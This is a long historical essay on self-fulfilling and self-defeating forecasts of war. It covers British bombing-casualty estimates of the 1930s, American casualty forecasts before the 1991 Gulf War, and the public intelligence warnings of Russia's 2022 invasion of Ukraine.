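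The public heard forecasts of bombing in politicians' speeches. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Two years later Winston Churchill predicted that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million Londoners into the countryside, without food, shelter or sanitation. Both speeches drew on the theory of the "knock-out blow", which held that a sudden bombardment of London and other cities would shatter the country within days or weeks, before it could mobilise. Brett Holman traces the theory's history in *The Next War in the Air*.

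By the 1930s almost everybody accepted the theory that bombing could destroy civilisation. *Death from the skies* (Sheffield, 2013) cites the 1936 film *Things to Come* as an expression of this fear. *The Bomber Saves Civilization*, a chapter by the air-power writer J. M. Spaight, mentions a popular book by A. A. Milne that took the same view. It also records one dissenter, the MP Austin Hopkinson, who argued in Parliament in March 1937 that fighting in the air was more likely to save civilisation than destroy it.

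Pacifists and militarists used the same visions of a ruined London to support opposite conclusions, according to *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), Holman's summary on Airminded of a book by the historian Uri Bialer. In an unofficial national ballot on peace, 10 million of 12 million voters favoured abolishing air forces, while 44 of 62 newspapers wanted an RAF equal to the strongest foreign air force within reach.

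Private organisations also published warnings. In October 1936 Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided to stop insuring against war risks. In June 1939 the Air Raid Defence League estimated in a pamphlet that 3,000 tons of bombs dropped over ten days might cause at least 200,000 casualties in congested districts. That is about 67 casualties per ton, close to the ratio the Home Office was using in secret. Titmuss found that officials and the man in the street expected much the same kind of war. A minister's fear of bombing might therefore have come from an Air Staff paper, a newspaper or the cinema.

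### Hospital beds, gas masks and evacuation

The secret figures most directly affected the civil service. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office worked out that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month and considered mass graves and lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

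Officials also feared panic. The first committee on evacuation, in 1931, thought its main task was to control a stampede, and suggested a police cordon around London. In 1937 and 1938 the Commissioner of Police asked for some 17,000 regular troops to keep order during the exodus. In October 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss, who read many thousands of official papers, found hardly any basis for this fear beyond instinct.

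The 1937 estimate spurred further planning for evacuation. The Home Office wrote in a memorandum that the new tonnage "strengthens the case for evacuating non-essential persons" from the most exposed areas. In the summer of 1938, a committee under Sir John Anderson drew up the principles of a scheme, which included arrangements for schoolchildren to leave in groups with their teachers. On 1 September 1939 the government began to move over 1.5 million people, including 800,000 children, according to *Child evacuees in the Second World War* (2019). Evacuation is the effect of the bombing forecast with the clearest evidence, because the planners received the estimate, cited it as a reason and moved people out of the target areas. However, The Spectator (1950), in a review of Titmuss's book, noted that only 45 percent of the expected number left under the official scheme.

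The British public had already reacted in September 1938, when Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Towns prepared for bombing. Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 September 1938*, a digest of that day's newspapers, describes Bolton's schools closing so that staff could fit gas masks there, and Cardiff planning nine miles of trenches to hold 24,000 people. The government handed out between 35 and 38 million masks. About 150,000 people went to Wales, and Holman puts the number who fled London in the hundreds of thousands.

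Officials took the flight from London as proof that civilians would panic, but ministers had withheld information for fear of panic, and their secrecy may have contributed to the flight. The Home Secretary did not want Anderson's report published during the crisis, and the government announced no evacuation plans until the evening of 29 September, when the worst was over. Titmuss thinks that this silence, together with the masks and trenches, kept people tense. Leaving London was also reasonable when war seemed days away, and the Home Office was secretly arranging trains out for anybody who turned up at certain stations.

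### Rearmament and the Munich agreement

Fear of bombing also decided which weapons Britain bought. Bialer found that it gave the RAF priority over the Army, and that even the Army planned to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on an expeditionary force for the Continent. But for years much of the RAF's money went on bombers. Ferguson explains that ministers hoped to deter Hitler with the prospect of ruined German cities, and assumed that he feared bombing as much as they did. Peden writes in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* that the historian Donald Watt doubted the Germans were as afraid of it.

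The crisis of September 1938 showed how little protection London had. *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of home defence, reports that only 5 of 29 available fighter squadrons had modern aircraft, and that their guns would not work properly above 15,000 feet. London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons, which were meant to keep bombers from flying low. Radar covered only part of the coast. Afterwards the Air Ministry gave priority to fighters and raised the planned number of home-based fighter squadrons from 38 to 50. By the following summer it had built up a reserve of 200 modern fighters, and the number of air-raid wardens and other civil defence volunteers had doubled to about a million.

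Under the Munich agreement, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland. Historians disagree about how far fear of bombing led the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, to accept this. Bialer gives it a large role, arguing that years of warnings had limited what ministers could contemplate and that the preoccupation with air attack went "beyond the bounds of rational reflections". History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* also treats simple fear as an important element in appeasement, the policy of meeting Germany's demands to avoid war, and argues that a search for more complicated motives has obscured it.

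A. J. P. Taylor took the opposite view in 1961. In Peden's summary, Taylor thought Chamberlain acted out of concern for the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not because of military weakness or fear of air attack. Chamberlain also hated war and thought he could not ask Britons to die to keep the Sudeten Germans in Czechoslovakia. Evans, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, lists fear of bombing and the memory of 1914–18 among the reasons the public opposed war. Other historians stress money and overstretch. In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff told ministers that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be able to defend its interests against Germany, Italy and Japan at once.

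Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders expected to have to fight Germany eventually and gave way in order to rearm first. This explanation overlaps with the one based on fear of bombing, because Britain needed time partly to build air defences, and the more deaths ministers expected, the more reason they had to delay war by a year. But the shortage of fighters was real, so even an accurate forecast of German bombing would have given Chamberlain a reason to wait, though a weaker one. Ferguson judges the same facts more harshly, and thinks the inflated estimates made ministers exaggerate what Hitler could do to Britain in 1938 and so miss the best moment to confront him.

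Churchill's position is evidence against treating the bombing forecasts as the decisive cause of appeasement. Few people had described the horrors of air attack more vividly, yet he condemned the Munich agreement and wanted an alliance against Germany. His example shows that someone could believe in the knock-out blow from the air and still think resistance was safer than concession. The forecasts probably strengthened Chamberlain's policy, but he had several other reasons to pursue it. The forecasts' influence on evacuation and on the choice of weapons is much easier to demonstrate.

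### What Germany gained from British fear

German officers thought the fear of bombing had helped Germany. In May 1939 the intelligence section of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, wrote that panic in London and Paris over air attack had contributed directly to the surrender at Munich. *The Easy War*, a chapter of Williamson Murray's history of the Luftwaffe, quotes the assessment. General Felmy, whose command would have bombed Britain, saw the same events as evidence of war hysteria that Germany should exploit. He took even the trenches dug in parks, which would have saved lives in a raid, as a sign of weakness.

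British planners were imagining the bombardment of London in 1922, when they had France in mind, so Germany could hardly have invented the fear. But Hitler used the threat of bombing when it suited him. In March 1939 he told the Czech leader, Emil Hacha, that bombers would leave half of Prague in ruins within two hours if Hacha refused to sign away his country. Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, wanted large numbers of aircraft partly so that Hitler could impress the world with them. The threat to Britain was mostly bluff at this stage. Murray writes that the Luftwaffe's unreadiness was one of Hitler's reasons for negotiating in 1938, and Felmy admitted in spring 1939 that it still lacked the means for a successful bombing offensive against Britain.

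The success at Munich then misled the Germans. Luftwaffe intelligence suggested that a war in eastern Europe might well stay local despite British and French promises to countries there. On 26 August 1939 Hitler wrote to Mussolini that he was willing to settle matters in the east even at the risk of complications with the West, and he gave air superiority as one reason. His pact with the Soviet Union and Germany's economic troubles also pushed him towards war, so British fear was at most one cause. Murray thinks that Hitler judged the caution of Western leaders fairly well but failed to see how angry their voters had become. The dread of bombing may have helped to prevent war in 1938, but it may also have made war more likely in 1939 by persuading Hitler that Britain would stay out.

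### Why the forecast was ten times too high

Germany did not attempt a knock-out blow when war began. Its bombers were busy in Poland, and afterwards Hitler wanted bases in the Low Countries and northern France before he opened an air and sea campaign against Britain. The mass raids on London, known as the Blitz, started in September 1940, and the main attacks ended the following May. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* compares the forecasts with the actual casualties. During the whole war, enemy action killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* plots the pre-war estimates against these losses month by month, using pessimistic assumptions, and finds that the predicted knock-out blow would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz.

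The planners did not overestimate the total weight of bombs. The 1937 figure implies 36,000 tons in sixty days, and Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom. But they were wrong about how fast the bombs would fall and where. Piloted aircraft dropped less on London in the whole war than the nearly 10,000 tons that planners expected in the first fortnight. The most that Germany claimed to have dropped in a day was 1,184 tons, on London in April 1941, about a third of the 3,500 tons that the Air Staff had thought possible.

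The largest error was in the deaths per ton. Night raids on big British cities in 1940–41 killed four or five people per ton of high explosive and caused between 15 and 20 casualties, including deaths, where the forecasts had assumed 50 or 72. At that rate, dropping the forecast 36,000 tons on such cities would have killed roughly 160,000 people, so correcting the deaths per ton lowers the forecast by a factor of almost four. The actual toll was lower still, at 60,000, because the attack was spread over years and over much emptier places. Across the whole country, bombing killed an average of less than one person per ton.

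Preparation explains some of the low casualty rate. Shelters spread people out at night, and evacuation reduced the number in the most dangerous districts. Casualties per head in outer boroughs such as Hampstead and Wandsworth were about a third of those in central ones like Bermondsey, so moving even a few miles lowered the risk. The German switch to night bombing also reduced the casualty rate, because day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton of bombs. But the switch cannot explain much of the forecasting error, since the Air Staff had based its multiplier on night raids.

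The corrected ratio of 38 casualties per ton for 1917–18 gives a rough upper limit on the effect of shelters and evacuation. If that was the right figure for an unprepared London, these measures cut casualties by a little more than half. This probably overstates their effect. Londoners also sheltered in 1917–18, when more than 100,000 went down into the underground stations night after night. The low ratios for Britain in the First World War and for Barcelona also suggest that 50 casualties per ton was too high from the start. On this reckoning, shelters and evacuation account for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. Most of the remaining factor of five came from bad assumptions about the bombs and German strategy.

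Preparation could explain more of the gap between forecast and actual deaths if it includes air defence. Fighters ordered by Chamberlain's government won the Battle of Britain in 1940 and limited what German bombers could do by day, though nobody can say how many deaths they prevented. Holman suspects that a massive surprise attack in September 1939 would have been much worse than the Blitz, because civilians and emergency services would have had no time to learn, but he accepts that Germany lacked the forces for one. The preparations certainly saved lives, so the forecast was partly self-defeating, but it would have been far too high even if the government had ignored it.

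The expected panic did not come either. According to The Spectator, officials had to coax people into leaving the cities, and psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted. The scale of homelessness surprised the authorities, because planners had concentrated on deaths and hysteria and given little thought to survivors without homes. Bombing made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941, and it drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed.

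## Forecasts of American casualties before the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In early September the magazine U.S. News & World Report published what it called an official estimate that a war with Iraq would leave 20,000 to 30,000 American soldiers dead or wounded. In the war, fought in January and February 1991, American forces had 148 killed in action and 467 wounded. The American forecasts were public, unlike the British bombing totals of 1937, so voters, members of Congress and Saddam Hussein could react to them.

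### The forecasts and the actual losses

The September figure reportedly came from Defense Department computer wargames. The George H. W. Bush administration would not comment on it, and it became an unofficial benchmark for the public debate, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*. The figure included the wounded, but that was easy to miss. In a column the Dupuy Institute dates to about 1 November, Jack Anderson cited Pentagon sources for a forecast of 20,000 to 30,000 killed in two weeks. If he was using the same estimate, he probably overstated the expected deaths by a factor of five or six. Trevor Dupuy, a retired Army colonel who forecast battle losses for a living, expected about one death in every six casualties.

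Dupuy was one of several outside analysts who published their own numbers that winter. The political scientist Barry Posen used casualty rates from earlier campaigns, while Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used a computer model. The Center for Defense Information, founded by the retired admiral Gene La Rocque and critical of the Pentagon, imagined a 12-week advance to Baghdad. Les Aspin (1991) based his forecast in *The Military Option* on hearings he had held as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, compared the quality of the two armies without using a model.

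| Date | Forecaster | Method | Killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Pentagon, as reported | Computer wargames | Not given | 20,000–30,000 |
| November 1990 | Posen | Losses in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | About 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 |
| December 1990 | Epstein | Computer model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| December 1990 | Dupuy, flanking attack | Computer model | 1,500 | 9,000 |
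| December 1990 | Dupuy, frontal attack | Computer model | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Before the war | Center for Defense Information | Assumed a drive to Baghdad | At least 10,000 | Not given |
| 8 January 1991 | Aspin | Judgement after hearings | 500–1,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| By mid-January 1991 | Dupuy, preferred plan | Computer model | 1,154 | 5,759 |
| 15 January 1991 | Mearsheimer | Comparison of the armies | Under 1,000 | Not given |
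| | **Actual losses in combat** | | **148** | **615** |

Another 235 Americans died in accidents and from other non-hostile causes, for a total of 383 deaths. Only Mearsheimer's forecast was right, but he had given an upper limit, and 900 deaths would also have been within it. He expected the coalition to win in a week or less, and like the others, he did not foresee the 38 days of bombing before the ground attack.

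The armed forces' internal estimates stayed high while outside estimates fell. In December medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead. In mid-February, a month into the bombing, Army personnel planners still forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

### How Dupuy's model worked

Dupuy's Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model drew on records of past fighting, including 752 engagements between divisions. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, explains that the model compared the strength of both sides and adjusted for how well each fought. Dupuy judged an army's effectiveness by whether it achieved its missions, how many casualties it inflicted for each one it suffered, and how much ground it gained. These measures let him account for leadership, training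 and morale, which a count of tanks leaves out.

For Kuwait he started with 435,000 American and allied troops against 480,000 Iraqis. Dupuy (1991), in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*, says he rated the American forces twice as effective as the Iraqis and thought that control of the air would triple their advantage. The coalition was slightly outnumbered, but by this reckoning it was more than five times as strong:

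(435,000 ÷ 480,000) × 2 × 3 ≈ 5.4.

To project losses over time, Dupuy's organisation combined its historical data with equations named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In their simplest form, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. If U is the number of coalition troops and I the number of Iraqis, then

dU/dt = −bI and dI/dt = −aU,

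where a and b measure how effective the coalition and Iraqi soldiers are. If the Iraqis fight until none are left and the coalition loses only a small part of its force, coalition losses come to about bI²/(2aU). Halving the number of Iraqis therefore cuts coalition losses to a quarter. Halving their effectiveness, b, cuts the losses only by half. A forecaster who overestimates the size of the enemy army will overestimate casualties by much more.

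### Why the forecasts were too high

Dupuy overestimated the size of the Iraqi army. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* cites a later Air Force survey, which estimated that only 336,000 Iraqi troops were in and near Kuwait in January 1991 because many units were under strength and many soldiers were on leave. Bombing and desertion then left 200,000 to 220,000 to face the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000 ground troops, 105,000 more than Dupuy had assumed. In the simple equations, these corrections reduce coalition losses by a factor of about 6.5, which would lower his preferred forecast from 5,759 casualties to roughly 900. This estimate is rough because his actual model was more complicated and most of the Iraqis surrendered or fled.

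In March 1991 Dupuy blamed his error on underestimating the effect of the bombing and the superiority of the coalition's troops, and on not expecting the Iraqis to be taken by surprise. When he changed these assumptions and recalculated, he got 496 casualties for the ground war, close to his estimate of 463 for the actual figure. The match proves little, since he already knew the result. Before the war he had said his estimates should be accurate to within 50 percent, but even half his preferred forecast would have been more than four times too high.

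The Army's own tables took less account of the enemy. Anderson reproduces one, based mainly on the First World War and Korea, that gives daily losses as a percentage of a unit's strength. A division attacking a fortified zone would lose 6.3 percent of its soldiers in battle on the first day and 3.2 percent on each later day. The planner picks the type of operation and multiplies the rate by the number of American troops, so the estimate is the same whether the defenders are elite guards or hungry conscripts. Applied to seven divisions of 15,000 soldiers, these rates give about 20,000 casualties in five days, the same number the Army's personnel planners were forecasting in February. This may be a coincidence, because planners had several tables to choose from.

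Epstein defended his model on the grounds that the Iraqis had not resisted: "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." But whether the Iraqis would fight was one of the main things a member of Congress needed to know. In *The Perfect Enemy*, political scientist John Mueller complains that even well-known accounts written after the victory hardly mention Iraqi morale. Before the next war with Iraq, Brookings' *Counting Casualties* gave a range of about 100 to 5,000 American deaths, depending mostly on how hard the Iraqis fought. The range reflected the uncertainty better than a single number would have, but a voter who would accept 100 deaths and reject 5,000 could not have used it to decide whether to support the war.

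### Whether the forecasts saved lives

A casualty forecast can be self-defeating if generals read it and choose a safer plan. In October 1990 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, presented a plan to attack Kuwait with the forces already in Saudi Arabia. President Bush and his advisers thought it unimaginative and likely to cause many deaths. They approved a larger offensive that would use a second Army corps from Germany and send armoured forces around the Iraqi defences through the western desert. On 8 November Bush announced that he would nearly double the American force.

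The Dupuy Institute thinks concern about casualties was part of the reason for this change. That concern may not have come from published forecasts, since officials had their own estimates, and a Pentagon wargame on 25 August had allegedly already led to major changes in planning. Schwarzkopf had told Bush on 4 August that driving the Iraqis out would mean doubling the planned force and waiting eight to ten months. U.S. News & World Report published its figure a month later. The press reports may have made it politically harder to approve a frontal attack, but the idea of sending a much larger army predated them.

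Dupuy's estimates give some idea of how many casualties the new plan could have prevented. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists five scenarios from his book of January 1991. A frontal attack would cause between 10,190 and 11,290 American casualties. Weeks of bombing and border raids followed by a ground assault, which was closer to what happened, would cause between 2,422 and 6,809. By his figures, the new plan reduced casualties by a factor of roughly two to four. The reported Pentagon estimate was at least 32 times too high, so most of the error would have remained even if the forecast alone had caused the change of plan. Dupuy's preferred forecast already assumed a safer plan and was still nine times too high.

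The high forecasts also had drawbacks. The corps from Germany was not ready until late February, more than a month after the bombing began. During that time, Saddam could have withdrawn his army largely intact and claimed it was undefeated. Anderson argues that the Army's overestimates also led it to prioritize medical support over combat power. That may have been a reasonable precaution, though, because a shortage of hospital beds would have led to more deaths than a surplus.

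### Congress and the public

Dupuy took his forecasts to Congress in December, when he testified to Aspin's committee. Edward Luttwak, a defence consultant, told members to expect thousands of deaths and said it would be "madness" to attack the Iraqi lines on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, published just after the war. Aspin used the same evidence to argue for force. He thought the most likely result was a rapid victory with 3,000 to 5,000 casualties, and saw only a small risk of a campaign costing 10,000 to 20,000. He concluded that the American interests at stake were worth a war if all else failed, and that members should vote to authorise one.

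Congress authorized the use of force on 12 January, by 250 votes to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate, where three changed votes would have defeated the resolution. Fear of heavy losses, like almost any other worry among senators, might have mattered in a vote that close. But most members voted with their party, and many opponents wanted to give economic sanctions more time, which they could have argued for even if they expected few deaths. Aspin supported the war despite his own forecast, which proved at least five times too high. Mearsheimer's forecast, the most accurate, appeared three days after the vote.

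Polls taken before the war also asked whether it would be worth fighting at various numbers of American deaths, and support fell as the number rose. Mueller, in *Policy and Opinion in the Gulf War*, which collects nearly 300 tables of polling data, concludes that the public's support for war was shallow. He thinks Bush led the country into war more by convincing people that it was inevitable than by persuading them that it was right or wise. If so, the most influential forecast of that winter was the president's own prediction of war, which made it easier for him to start one. Merton's two hostile countries, by contrast, drift into war because each expects it.

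The high casualty forecasts made the result look better. The Los Angeles Times described an almost flawless war, and Schwarzkopf called the low losses "miraculous". Mueller pointed out that support for the war never had time to fall, because the fighting lasted only six weeks and few Americans died. The war therefore could not show whether the public would have accepted the thousands of deaths that most forecasters had predicted.

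### What Saddam Hussein expected

Before any of these forecasts appeared, Saddam Hussein already believed that Americans could not tolerate heavy losses. In July 1990, shortly before he invaded Kuwait, he told the American ambassador that her society "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle". Scholars have studied tapes and documents that American forces captured after 2003. According to the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents What We Now Know About Saddam's Iraq*, Saddam thought his army could fight the United States to a standstill in Kuwait and that fear of casualties would make the Americans pull out early. These beliefs contributed directly to his decision to invade.

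*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) also links Saddam's decision to invade with his view of the end of the Cold War. He expected the United States to have no equal for about five years, and he feared what it and Israel would do with that power. This fits with his view of American casualties, since a leader can fear a country's air force and still think its voters would give up after a bloody battle.

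Once the crisis began, Saddam and his ministers followed American politics closely. He told his intelligence services to bring him news about the United States and leave the analysis to him. At a meeting in October 1990, he and his ministers discussed Cheney's television interviews, the coming congressional elections and the holidays. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, thought Bush would not risk a war that ran into December, because a president who brought corpses home at Christmas would be "skinned alive". Aziz did not need a forecast of 20,000 casualties to conclude this. But some historians who have worked with the captured records think American warnings about the risks of war strengthened Saddam's belief that he could keep Kuwait. At most, the published forecasts probably reinforced an opinion he already held.

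Saddam acted on that opinion at the end of January 1991 by sending troops across the Saudi border to seize the town of Khafji. Coalition aircraft had been bombing his army for almost two weeks, and it had had no chance to inflict losses on the ground. One of the Iraqi planners later said the aim was to force the coalition into a land battle that could become a war of attrition. One of the two corps involved had orders to cause as many casualties as possible and take prisoners. Saddam told his commanders that if they succeeded, the war would be short and "the enemy's wailing and mourning will be heard everywhere". On another occasion he said losing four Iraqis for every American would be a great victory.

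The plan depended on the Americans sending in ground troops. American commanders suspected a trap, so they relied on air attacks and left it mainly to Saudi and Qatari forces to retake the town. The Iraqis withdrew on 31 January, defeated in part by the coalition's caution about casualties, which Saddam had taken for a weakness. By their own count, they lost 66 killed, 137 wounded and 566 missing.

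Saddam Hussein called the war a victory, and in August 1991 he gave his advisers a different explanation for the American defeat in Vietnam, that corporations and taxpayers had refused to pay for the war. But *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* (2006) describes a Defense Department study of captured records and interviews, which found that before the 2003 invasion he was still so sure the United States would not accept casualties that he never believed it would invade. Because this belief survived his defeat in 1991, it probably did not depend much on what American analysts had published before that war.

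### Experiments on casualties and support for war

Mueller had started a long debate about how casualties affect public support for war with *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. If expected casualties had the same effect, a government that persuaded people to expect 3,000 casualties instead of 30,000 would gain about 15 points. But Mueller measured reactions to losses that had already happened. The total number of casualties can only rise during a long war, so their effect is hard to separate from that of growing weariness or other bad news.

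An experiment can isolate the effect of casualty figures by giving randomly chosen groups different figures and keeping everything else the same. Scott Gartner ran six such experiments for *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (2008), with almost 3,000 participants in all. Three were about the Iraq war that began in 2003 and three about imaginary interventions. Support fell when recent casualties were high and when they were rising. Gartner argues that people use both the number and the trend to estimate how many casualties a war will eventually cause. On this account, once the fighting starts, people weigh a published forecast against their own estimates from the news.

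In *Success Matters* (2005–06), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler used surveys about the same war in Iraq to study how many deaths Americans would accept. People tolerated more deaths if they thought the war was right, and more still if they also expected it to succeed. The expectation of success mattered most. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman objected in 2007 that supporting a war might instead lead people to say it is going well. Researchers can answer this objection with an experiment in which they randomly vary the stated chance of victory.

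The two findings are compatible, because a casualty forecast is also evidence about who will win. Someone who hears that 30,000 Americans will die in Kuwait may conclude that the Iraqi army is formidable and that the war could fail. To measure how much of the reaction comes from the deaths themselves, researchers have to state both the number of deaths and the chance of success, and vary them independently. Real forecasts usually combine the two. Aspin told Congress in the same paper to expect thousands of casualties and a quick victory, and the prediction of victory may have influenced people's reactions more than the casualty estimate did.

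A well-designed experiment can show that a casualty forecast changes what people say about a war, which is the hardest effect to establish from history, but not whether it would change senators' votes or an enemy's plans. Participants also usually get one figure, from researchers they have no reason to doubt. In January 1991, by contrast, Americans could choose between forecasts of fewer than 1,000 deaths and at least 10,000, and it was easy to believe whichever suited the opinion they already held.

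## The public warning that Russia would invade Ukraine

On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post reported that Russia was planning to attack Ukraine on several fronts early in 2022, with up to 175,000 troops. The story was based on an American intelligence document that the White House had deliberately leaked. Over the next twelve weeks the United States and Britain published Russian troop numbers, alleged plots and likely invasion dates. This practice of deliberately publishing findings a government would normally keep secret is called intelligence disclosure. Unlike the Gulf War casualty forecasts, which were not written for Saddam Hussein to read, the warnings about Ukraine were partly meant to deter Vladimir Putin from invading. He invaded on 24 February 2022.

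### What the two governments made public

| Date | Source | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 | US | The number of Russian troops near Ukraine is worrying, but an invasion is not imminent |
| 3 December | US | Russia plans an attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops in 100 battalion groups, 50 of which are already in place |
| 14 January 2022 | US | Russian operatives are in position to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine and blame Ukraine for it |
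| 20 January | US | Russia is recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government (four named) |
| 22 January | Britain | Russia wants to make Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP, head of a puppet government |
| 28 January | US | Russia is building field hospitals and stockpiling blood |
| 3 February | US, with British agreement | Russia has planned a fake atrocity video, with corpses and actors playing mourners |
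| 11 February | US | An invasion could begin any day, perhaps before 20 February, and Americans should leave Ukraine |
| 13 February | US official, unnamed | Putin will give the order on Wednesday 16 February |
| 16 February | US officials, unnamed | Russia's announced withdrawal is false, and perhaps 7,000 more troops have arrived |
| 23 February | US, through press reports | A full-scale attack will come within 48 hours |

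Ukraine's own military intelligence agency released a map of possible attack routes in November, before a similar one appeared in the Washington Post (Riemer 2022, *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*). The agency's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said at the time that he expected the attack in January or February.

The American decision to go public owed a lot to 2014, when Russia seized Crimea using soldiers in unmarked uniforms. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) reports that senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew about those soldiers. Several people who had served under Obama worked for Joe Biden in 2021 and did not want to repeat the experience. This time a White House team picked findings that might spoil Russian plans or propaganda, and the intelligence agencies decided which ones they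 could release without exposing a source. For a 2026 reconstruction in the Guardian, reprinted in the Taipei Times, Shaun Walker interviewed more than 100 insiders, including a European official who described receiving classified American briefings and reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later.

Apart from satellite images, officials mostly released conclusions without the evidence behind them. When Ned Price, the State Department spokesman, described the fake video, an Associated Press reporter asked to see the declassified information. Price replied that he had just delivered it. Outsiders could check troop numbers against commercial satellite images but had no way to check claims about Russia's plans.

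Publishing intelligence can also deprive a government of the sources it needs for its next forecast. In 1927 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far less of its secret diplomatic traffic. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division, thought the Americans had said too much. If Putin knew where the leaks in his regime were, he could plant false threats for the Americans to find.

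### A forecast its authors hoped would fail

On 17 February Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". If Russia did not invade, he said, the United States would be relieved that Russia had proved its predictions wrong, and would accept any criticism. Six days earlier, when a reporter brought up the faulty intelligence about Iraq, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, replied that the government had used intelligence to start a war in 2003 and was now trying to stop one. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had told Parliament in January that the disclosures would help to achieve "credible deterrence".

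Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these statements. Teirilä (2024), in *Deterrence by Exposure?*, hypothesises that the releases were mainly meant to deter Russia, by making its denials so hard to sustain that Putin would change course. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, argues that the main audience was sceptical allies and that deterring Russia came second. Riemer doubts that the West was trying to deter Russia at all, because a government that was ready to fight would have protected its best sources for use in the war. Dylan and Maguire suggest that the aim may have changed. The releases up to January mostly warned of an invasion, while the later ones concentrated on Russia's excuses for it, perhaps because officials had begun to give up on prevention and wanted to make sure that the world blamed Russia. But the releases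 may have changed only because Russian planning had progressed.

Accuracy alone is a poor test of a warning that officials publish to try to prevent what it predicts. In 1961, British intelligence believed that Iraq was about to attack newly independent Kuwait. Britain sent troops and no attack came. Dylan and Maguire use the case to show how a self-defeating warning can make the intelligence behind it look wrong. Teirilä observes that if the public warnings had stopped the invasion of Ukraine, people would have thought them false and alarmist. If the United States had put the chance of war at 90 percent, its penalty under the squared-error rule would have been 0.01 if war came and 0.81 if it didn't, even though it wanted to prevent the war.

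A warning's accuracy affects whether people believe the next one. Governments that had been wrong about Iraq had trouble convincing people about Ukraine. If the warnings had deterred Russia, they would have looked wrong and might have damaged trust in the same way. Dylan and Maguire even imagine a public inquiry into the intelligence failure. But judging what the warnings achieved means comparing the winter of 2021–22 with one in which Washington and London kept quiet, and the campaign's admirers and critics strongly disagree about what would have happened then.

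### Why the warnings did not deter Putin

Putin received the forecast in early November 2021, a month before the leak to the Washington Post, when Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow. Burns told Putin by telephone that the United States believed he was preparing to invade, and warned him of the consequences, including economic punishment. Putin ignored this and talked about an American warship in the Black Sea. Burns went home expecting war. Biden repeated the economic threat in a video call with Putin on 7 December.

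Teirilä compares deterrence to crime prevention, which requires a potential offender to expect both capture and punishment. The disclosures made it almost certain that the world would catch Russia, but they did little to make the punishment more frightening. In *Out of the Shadows*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) lists reasons why Putin thought he could bear the punishment. Biden had ruled out sending American troops. Russia had built up financial reserves, and Europe depended on its gas. Putin, like most Western officials, also expected Russia to beat the Ukrainian army quickly. The Russian government estimated that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight, according to an estimate that a Western intelligence service obtained.

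By Riemer's reasoning, the public warnings may even have confirmed to Putin that the Americans would not fight, though he hardly needed confirmation. Some critics made the more serious charge that the warnings pushed him into a war he might have avoided. Zelensky and his advisers worried about this in January. Dylan and Maguire also ask whether Putin could have backed down without losing face once other governments had exposed his plans. Critics who make this charge assume that without the warnings, he would have settled for concessions.

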